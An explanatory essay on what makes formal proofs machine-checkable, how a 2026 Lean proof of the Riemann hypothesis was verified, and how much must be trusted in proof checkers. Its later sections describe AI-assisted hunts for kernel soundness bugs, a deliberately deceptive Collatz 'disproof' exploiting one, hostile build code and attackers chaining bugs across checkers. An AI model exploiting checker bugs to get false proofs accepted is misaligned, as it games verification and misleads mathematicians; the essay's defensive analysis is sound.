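# What makes formal mathematics checkable, and whether code, science, forecasts and advice can be checked the same way

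## What is a formal proof, and what makes it checkable?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in an artificial language with an exact grammar, where every step follows one of a fixed list of rules. Checking it takes no judgement, so a computer program can decide whether it is correct. John Harrison, in *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice* (2008), connects this with an old expectation about proofs in general, that a patient reader of modest ability should be able to check a clearly written proof they could never have found themselves.

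Most mathematics is not written this way. Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, and Thomas Hales notes in *Formal Proof* (2008) that they skip routine steps, assume a lot of background and rely on intuition wherever a trained reader could fill in the argument. Whether a missing step is a gap or a fair omission is partly a matter of opinion. This mostly works, but some errors get through. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for a decade before anyone found the flaw. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal balls, came to 300 pages plus about 40,000 lines of computer code. The referees ran a seminar on it for a long time, and an editor then wrote to Hales that they could not certify the proof and had run out of energy. Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years according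 to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### Language, axioms and rules

A formal system has three parts. The first is a formal language, which is a set of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas. For example, in a very small language, the letters A, B and C are formulas, and if p and q are formulas then so is p → q, which reads "p implies q". (Brackets settle the order in longer formulas.) So B → C is a formula, but → → B is not.

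The system also has axioms, which are formulas accepted without proof, and inference rules, which produce new formulas from existing ones. The best known rule is modus ponens, which produces q from p and p → q. A derivation, or formal proof, is a finite list of formulas in which each one is an axiom, is a premise of the argument, or follows by a rule from earlier formulas in the list. It proves the last formula in the list.

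None of this depends on what the formulas mean. The Trinity College Dublin notes *Formal systems* state that a formal system does not include an interpretation, even though people usually care about the system because it has a useful one. Harrison points out that pure logic allows someone to read "1" and "2" as both naming the number seven, and "+" as multiplication, which makes "1 + 1 = 2" false. Only further axioms about numbers rule such readings out. A program that checks derivations compares only the shapes of formulas and has no other access to their meaning.

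### A derivation small enough to check by hand

Take three premises: A, A → B, and B → C. The claim is that C follows from them. Here is a derivation.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | premise |
| 2 | A → B | premise |
| 3 | B → C | premise |
| 4 | B | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | C | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |

A checker for derivations of this kind needs the list of premises, the claimed conclusion and the table. It works as follows.

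1. Take the lines in order, from the top.
2. If the justification is "premise", look for exactly that formula in the list of premises. If it is not there, reject.
3. If the justification is "modus ponens, lines i and j", confirm that lines i and j both come before the current line, and that line j consists of the formula on line i, then an arrow, then the formula on the current line. If not, reject.
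4. Reject any other justification.
5. After the last line, compare its formula with the claimed conclusion. Accept if the two are identical, and otherwise reject.

Lines 1 to 3 are in the list of premises. At line 4, the checker joins A from line 1 to the current line, B, with an arrow and finds the result, A → B, on line 2. At line 5, it builds B → C the same way and finds it on line 3. The last formula, C, is the claim, so the checker accepts the proof.

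Suppose an author leaves out B and writes, as line 4, "C, by modus ponens, lines 1 and 3". The checker rejects the derivation at that line because the rule requires line 3 to be A → C, and it is B → C. C does follow from these premises, as the longer version showed, so the rejection shows only that this derivation fails. Cited lines must come earlier because otherwise an author could support line 4 with line 5 and line 5 with line 4.

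The accepted version establishes only that C follows from the premises. If A means "it froze last night", B means "the road is icy" and C means "the bus will be late", the derivation still passes. But if the council gritted the road, the second premise is false and the bus may well be on time, and rechecking the five lines won't reveal this.

### The statement and its proof

The claim that C follows from the three premises is a statement, and the five lines are one proof of it. There could be other proofs, longer or clumsier. Someone who wants to use the result has to understand the statement, but does not need to read the proof once a checker has passed it.

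In serious mathematics, a formal statement consists of the claim and every definition it relies on, but it is still usually tiny beside the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with machine-checkable proofs in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. They distinguish the validity of the derivation from whether the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking and whether the answer is important. A mechanical check of the proof covers only its validity. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, similarly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, which people must judge.

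### How Lean follows the same pattern

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them by machine. Other proof assistants include Rocq (until recently called Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and Hales describes it as the most popular of these systems among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which new proofs can cite.

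Lean replaces the numbered lines of the toy derivation with a single expression. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function: give it a proof of P and it returns a proof of Q. The University of Nottingham lecture notes *Propositional logic* print Lean's proof for what is, apart from the letters, the derivation above:

`q2r (p2q p)`

Here `p` is a proof of P, `p2q` is a proof that P implies Q, and `q2r` is a proof that Q implies R. Applying `p2q` to `p` gives a proof of Q (line 4 of the table), and applying `q2r` to the result gives a proof of R (line 5). The hasty author's version would be `q2r p`, which applies a function that takes only proofs of Q to a proof of P. Lean rejects it as a type mismatch, much as many programming languages report an error when code adds a number to a list.

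People rarely write long proofs in this form. They write tactics, short commands that generate the underlying expression. Dan Abramov's beginner's introduction, *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), uses a tactic called `rfl`, which proves equations whose two sides are the same. It succeeds on 2 = 2 and fails on 2 = 3. It also succeeds on 3 + 3 = 6, because Lean unfolds the definitions on both sides before comparing them, which the toy checker cannot do.

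The tactics' output goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the procedure for a proof exported to a file. The kernel takes the definitions and theorems one at a time and confirms that each name is new and each statement is well formed. For a theorem, it then works out what the supplied proof proves and compares that with the declared statement. The toy checker compared formulas in the same way, but with a simpler language and fewer rules. HOL Light has only ten inference rules and three axioms, and its kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code.

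The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the method used to find it doesn't need to be reliable. Lean's reference manual explains that a faulty tactic cannot make the system unsound, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds. Rocq divides the work in the same way, and its manual calls this the de Bruijn criterion. A person or an AI model searching for a proof doesn't need to be reliable either, because the kernel checks the result.

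Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, used this freedom on a large scale. They took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and asked whether each law implies each of the others, which makes 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers and automated provers worked on these by any available method, and their answers went into a shared repository, where Lean checked them. Earlier online collaborations had depended on human moderators to review each contribution, which would have been impractical at this scale.

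AI systems have since produced single proofs far too long for any referee to read. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines of Lean, which AI generated in 11 days. This was autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November has 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

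### Six features, and a test for other fields

Several properties of formal proof work together in these examples, and they can come apart, so it helps to have separate names for them.

- Precise statements: the formal statement and its definitions fix exactly which claim the proof has to establish.
- A small trusted checker: confidence in a proof of any length rests on a program short enough for people to inspect and to rewrite independently.
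- Checking cheaper than finding: a machine can run through a finished proof mechanically, whereas the search for one may take years and has no guarantee of success.
- Steps checkable one at a time: each step depends only on the rules and on the earlier results that it cites.
- Repeatable verdicts: anyone who runs the same checker on the same file should get the same answer.
- Fixed axioms: everyone can see, and agree in advance, what the proof may assume.

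Other fields have practices that go by similar names. Programmers test, scientists replicate and journals review. A practice counts here as an analogue of one of the six features if it does the same job in its own field, and five questions bring out how well it does it:

1. What object does someone check?
2. By what procedure?
3. At what cost?
4. How often does a wrong output pass?
5. What does a pass leave unchecked?

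In formal mathematics, we check a proof by running the kernel on a proof file together with a formal statement. This takes mostly computer time, once the proof has been put into formal language. That work took most of two decades for the Kepler conjecture, but the labour required is now falling fast.

Wrong outputs have been rare. Hales wrote in 2008 that users of the best proof assistants had found about three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof retracted because of such a bug, in 1995, from a system he did not rank among the best. But those figures come from people who were trying to write correct proofs, and they may not hold for an automated search that exploits any loophole it finds. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for them. The fourth question therefore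 needs an answer for both honest work and this kind of search.

The bus example already shows most of what a passing check leaves unchecked: the premises might be false, or the formulas might not mean what the reader supposes. Abramov demonstrates the first problem by declaring 2 = 3 as an axiom, after which Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6 without any error. The kernel is working correctly, since the conclusion does follow from the axiom.

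The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives five criteria for tasks that are easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked on a continuous scale. Like the list above, Wei's covers the effort a check takes and its errors. It has no separate entry for what a pass leaves out, and one of his examples suggests that it needs one. He writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the pages load and the photographs appear, but can't find out by clicking around whether the site leaks passwords or will stay up when ten million people arrive at once.

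## How was the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) notes that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Mathematicians would normally begin by reading the paper, but Alpöge had released the proof only as Lean code. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye 2026) counted 17,507,967 lines of it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct.

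Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Maier explains that this puts the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes are below a given number.

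Eight days before Alpöge's note, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposed four questions for judging a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people took the code as proof that those papers were right, while others thought a Lean check showed very little. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Buzzard's questions: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The two communities answered these questions about Alpöge's proof.

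### Is the formal statement right?

Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge could use. It came from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The code opens with `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop`, which names a statement without asserting that it is true. The statement follows in five parts, each given here with its meaning.

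- `∀ (s : ℂ)`: for every complex number s,
- `riemannZeta s = 0`: if the zeta function is zero at s,
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: and no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1),
- `s ≠ 1`: and s is not 1,
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition with n excludes the trivial zeros. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition that s is not 1 keeps an arbitrary choice in Mathlib from affecting the hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function on the complex numbers in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it a value there.

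The statement is short because `riemannZeta` stands for a great deal of earlier work. Alpöge's code proves five main theorems. Their statements and everything they depend on come to 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on), all from Lean and Mathlib rather than from Alpöge. That made the first question unusually easy to answer. By contrast, Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks the definitions.

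Many reports described the result as a proof of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, notes that the term here covers only the version for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Some mathematicians use the same name for a claim about a much wider family of functions, which Alpöge's theorems do not cover.

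### Does the code compile?

Compiling a library means running all its tactics and having the kernel check the results, which takes a powerful computer for a library of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the autumn, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

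Sutherland compiled Alpöge's library on the day of the release and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules (the library's separate files) compiled without errors. By the next day, dozens of other people had reported the same result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work from Alpöge's published archive and put his scripts online with a log of the problems he met (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, 2026).

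Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped produce the proof. The agent launched compilers and checkers that other people could run without it, so nobody had to rely on its opinion of the mathematics.

Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems. There were three, all standard in Lean: that logically equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. The list would have exposed two simple ways of cheating. One is to write Lean's placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, which adds an extra axiom to the list for any theorem that relies on it. The other is to add a false assumption, such as Abramov's 2 = 3, which would also appear in the list.

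### Does it prove that statement?

A library can compile and use only the standard axioms, yet still prove something other than what its main theorem appears to state. If one of the 175,187 files defined its own `RiemannHypothesis` as the statement that 1 = 1, the library could prove "RiemannHypothesis" in a single step, and the last line would look right. Reading every file to rule this out would take far too long.

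So the community wrote a separate file, called the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. People can read it without looking at any of Alpöge's code. The community then ran a tool named comparator on the challenge and Alpöge's library (the "solution"). Lean's reference manual describes the procedure.

1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops running code from interfering with the rest of the computer.
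2. It exports the result, which means writing the finished definitions, statements and proofs to a file.
3. Outside the sandbox, it loads this file and replays the proofs through Lean's kernel.
4. It checks that the theorem proved in the file has the same statement as the one in the challenge.

The challenge takes `RiemannHypothesis` from Mathlib, so a solution that gave the name another meaning would fail the last step. According to Lean's documentation for the tool, a pass guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only axioms from a list the user supplies, and passes the kernel's check. This guarantee depends on conditions, including that the sandbox works and the kernel is correct.

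The manual recommends comparator only for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards. The Riemann hypothesis qualifies because it carries a million-dollar prize. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official copies to check that the library had not been altered, and they were identical.

A second program, con-leche, has a comparison mode written independently of comparator, and it confirmed all five theorems on the evening of the release. Comparator's full run was still going when Sutherland updated his page at 22:05 UTC. The next day, the communities reported that both tools agreed.

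### Is the proof valid, or did it exploit a bug?

The answers so far depend on Lean's kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past the kernel by exploiting a bug, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's developers soon fixed that bug, but the kernel could have had others, and 17 million lines of AI-written code could easily have exploited one without anyone noticing.

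The usual protection against bugs in a proof checker is to run the proof through several checkers by different programmers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one will hopefully be absent from another. Lean's own kernel and a checker called lean4lean each replayed all 175,187 modules without rejecting any. Two more programs checked the export as a whole. nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. con-leche, which Breitner had only just created, accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

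These times don't include preparing the export. Compiling the original library took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. But only one person has to do that and share the result. Sutherland put the export online as a 7.7-gigabyte download, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Anyone with roughly 50 gigabytes of free memory can run con-leche on it.

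Checking the export is also safer than compiling the Lean source code. Lean runs tactics while it compiles a file, and a library can include its own. Hostile code could delete files, alter how Lean interprets a statement or tamper with the report that everything has passed. The export contains no code to run. It is a list of definitions, statements and proof expressions, like the five-line table for A, B and C but vastly longer, and the checker only reads it.

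Hostile code could therefore act only during the build, where it might still change what goes into the export. If it inserted an invalid proof, the checkers should reject the proof. If it changed the statement, the comparison with the challenge should fail. If the export contained a valid proof of the right statement, the code's purpose wouldn't matter. Someone could still craft a file to trigger a bug in one particular checker, so the community used several.

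### What the check did not supply

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis in their work without understanding why it is true, but most of them also want to understand it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) greeted the news with "Amazing!" and wrote that the goal is understanding, not a race to prove something first by pressing a button.

Jay reports that only one of Alpöge's files had any comments to help readers. Alpöge wrote in his note that he was not releasing a paper because of its length, which he put at more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone will read.

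Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the proof with two other AI-assisted results announced the same day, from most to least "digested". The other two show that a solution to equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time.

| Result | What mathematicians had to read |
|---|---|
| Breakdown for the Euler equations | A human-readable proof, also formalised in Lean |
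| Breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper whose general strategy is clear but which needs proper rewriting, with a Lean version |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

All three had formal proofs, so the order reflects only how much people had understood. Tao expected the last one to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

People started on this at once and soon had an outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes that holds across whole intervals of numbers arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function: a non-trivial zero with real part less than 1/2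 would have a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, which the second stage rules out. Rubinstein's own guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it had yet proved outright.

The code also shrank quickly. Volunteers trimmed it to 13.7 million lines, and on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through comparator with six kernels, and it passed after five hours. The five statements hadn't changed, so nobody needed to reconsider whether they were right. Dehaye, who had been working on his own shorter version, still did not find the new proof elegant.

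In the same week, on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had studied it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend a year polishing the draft, but after Alpöge's announcement it seemed best to release it at once. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

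Persiflage thought that Vakil should not have posted the draft, because that implied the society's president endorsed it. The standing of the person presenting a proof matters much more when there is no formal version to check. Conrad's months of reading gave Vakil reason for hope, and the reported problems gave others reason for doubt, but neither settled whether the proof worked. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether each problem is a misreading, a gap that Masullo can fill or an error that invalidates the proof.

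## How much must be trusted when a proof checker says yes?

To accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had to trust several programs, the computers that ran them and the formal statement, but not Alpöge or Claude. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to establish the intended theorem. Designers of proof assistants have spent about half a century trying to keep it small.

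### Storing proofs or protecting theorems

One approach is the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant satisfies if a small program can check its proofs independently. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes this definition from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the Automath project in the 1960s. The checking program only has to confirm that every step obeys one of a few logical rules, so it can be short even if the proof takes up several megabytes. Anyone who doubts a result can run a checker they trust, or write one.

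This requires the proof assistant to record the whole proof, down to the individual rules. In the early 1970s, stored proofs easily filled the memory available to Robin Milner's Stanford LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). It ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer rubbing out early steps on a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

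To stop other code from declaring a theorem it hasn't proved, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type that only a small core of the program can create. The core contains the axioms and the inference rules. Its modus ponens function takes two theorems, p and p → q, and returns the theorem q. An author who tried to get C from A and B → C would get an error message. The rest of the system can call the core's functions in any order, but the programming language gives it no other way to make a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way.

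The drawback is that a sceptic receives no proof to check and has to trust the core. Paulson, who created Isabelle, doesn't think much is lost. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He also objects to how much some proof-storing systems put in their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, the natural numbers are built by starting with 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic axioms, outside the core, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is laborious, but he recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone who cares mainly about soundness.

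Neither design requires anyone to read the proof. Paulson wants people to be able to read it, and treats readability as a third source of trust. Some mathematicians want assurance that doesn't depend on computers at all, and to them an independent checker is just more code. A readable proof, with its intermediate claims written out, can also expose a wrong definition, because the argument will differ from what an expert expects.

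### What a passed check gives someone reason to believe

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asks how a listener could use it as evidence. Both he and Lean's manual leave people to judge what the formal statement means.

Pollack thinks that believing something requires a personal experience of understanding it. Nobody can have that experience with a derivation millions of lines long, but a person can read a short checker, see that it accepts only steps the logic allows, and so come to believe what it accepts. This works only when the checker is easier to read than the proofs. The computer scientist J Moore once said that for years, anyone who wanted to believe the results of NQTHM, an early prover, would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer.

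Few people who rely on Lean have read its kernel. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman doesn't claim to know that such a result is true before studying it. Most users seem to be in the same position. But this authority is unusually easy to challenge, because a doubter can run a different program on the same file without learning any of the mathematics.

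### The layers of the trusted base

A yes from Lean depends on at least five things.

- The logic. If the rules allowed a contradiction, a perfect checker would accept proofs of anything. Hales recalls that Bertrand Russell's paradox of 1901 had this effect on the set theory of the day. Lean's logic is now closely tied to the modern version. According to Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, it is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino add that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.
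- The kernel's code. The logic can be sound while the program that implements it has a mistake.
- The compiler and runtime. These turn the kernel's source code into machine instructions and supply basic services, such as arithmetic on very large numbers.
- The operating system and hardware. A faulty memory chip could in principle turn a no into a yes. People can rerun the checker on a different processor and operating system, and Pollack finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same error.
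- The formal statement, together with the software that displays it. A checker works on an internal version of the formula, while a person reads a printed one. If the printing program is wrong, the person approves a different theorem from the one the checker passed.

Pollack argues that checking a proof by machine is different in kind from reading it, because trusting the hardware depends partly on physics, and so on experiment. A reader's brain could also malfunction, but mathematicians don't ordinarily need a scientific theory of the brain before they trust someone's reading of a proof.

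### The bugs of 2026

The low bug counts that Hales gave in 2008 came from honest use. In 2026 people began using AI to search deliberately for soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. They usually try to prove falsehood itself, because every other statement follows from it.

In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of falsehood and found seven in Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Hostile code could exploit the bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that the bug didn't affect comparator, which runs the kernel separately.

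On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. De Moura traces the error to a missing check in the kernel's handling of some inductive types. Lean's ordinary front end makes this check, so only code that sent definitions straight to the kernel could avoid it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of falsehood and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

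Kumar meant the "disproof" to deceive people only briefly, as part of his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light that he helped to write. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet about such bugs, and one of the bettors notes that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could see the cheat. So Paulson's third source of trust worked here. The same bettor predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive both human and AI review, but the other bettor disputes this.

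In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of flaw. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For an extreme input, the function's mathematical definition gave empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that combining the two answers produces a contradiction, and hence a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof used an optional feature that accepts the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Anyone who looked at the list of axioms the proof used would have seen a fourth one beside Lean's three standard ones. The developers fixed the worst part in about three hours and the rest within five days.

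People found the two July kernel bugs and the Rocq bugs by deliberately looking for bugs, and Trail of Bits found the text flaw while trying out an AI code review tool. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring about the proofs already in circulation, but we still don't know how many bugs remain.

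### When a second checker helps

Suppose a false proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past one checker, and the same chance of getting past another. If the two failures are independent, the chance that it gets past both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The general rule is:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If the two checkers are independent, the second accepts only 1 in 1,000 of the false proofs that get past the first. If it accepts one in ten of them instead, the result is 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. If the second checker copies the faulty part of the first, it accepts nearly all of them, and running it adds almost nothing.

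Lean's checkers vary in how independent they are of the official kernel. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it translates the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, while nanoda, which was implemented separately, did not have the bug. When Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, he found more programming mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught them all. Two days earlier, Paulson had written that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Selsam's cases are counterexamples, though they came from a search for bugs, not from a proof that someone had offered as genuine.

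Nanoda nevertheless accepted Kumar's file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the file also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression. Nanoda did inspect it, but Kumar used a week-old version with a bug that wrongly allowed the expression. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

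The multiplication above assumes that false proofs run into bugs by accident. An attacker who wants a false proof accepted needs only one file that every checker accepts. Suppose each checker has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a bug the attacker can find. Then the chance that two independent checkers both contain one is 1 in 100, even if an honest proof would hit either bug only once in a million attempts. The attacker also has to combine the two bugs in one file, which Kumar's example shows is possible. A second checker still makes the attack harder, but by a much smaller factor than the figures for accidents suggest, and only if users keep both programs up to date.

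### Checkers with a proof of their own

Using more checkers reduces the risk from programming errors, but a proof that the checker is correct could remove it. Breitner first tried to make a checker that used set theory to justify every step it took. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the large amount of extra work for each proof made it too slow for practical use. His next attempt, Con-leche, avoids that extra work by having a single proof about the checker itself, which covers every file the checker will ever accept.

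The proof builds a model by assigning a set to everything in an accepted file. A statement becomes a set, and any proof of it must be a member of that set. Falsehood becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of falsehood, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

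The guarantee has conditions, and de Moura lists them.

- Set theory must be consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel must have been right to accept con-leche's proof.
- The compiler and runtime must run con-leche as written.

Con-leche's proof is one fixed file that other kernels can also check. Without that, the second condition would look circular, since the official kernel is one of the programs people were worried about. For the guarantee to fail at this condition, con-leche would have to contain a bug, and the kernel would have to wrongly accept the exact part of the proof that should have exposed it.

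For the third condition, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The result, con-ron, would share any flaw in that method. But it uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and con-ron on the Riemann proof, and both accepted it.

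A partly verified checker gives less protection than the word "verified" suggests. Mario Carneiro has been working on a proof of lean4lean's correctness for years, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. But in July the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part.

Large libraries may become a problem for all of these programs. One Lean project already has over 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't scale to that size. If rechecking takes too much computing power for most people, fewer will do it.

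### Is proof a social process?

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised the best known objection to all this in their 1979 attack on the formal verification of computer programs. Pollack quotes them as saying that a proof increases confidence in a theorem only after it has gone through "the social mechanisms of the mathematical community". Mathematicians read, criticise and simplify the proof, and use it elsewhere. They argued that a machine-checked proof can't gain credibility gradually like this, so people either believe it on faith or don't believe it.

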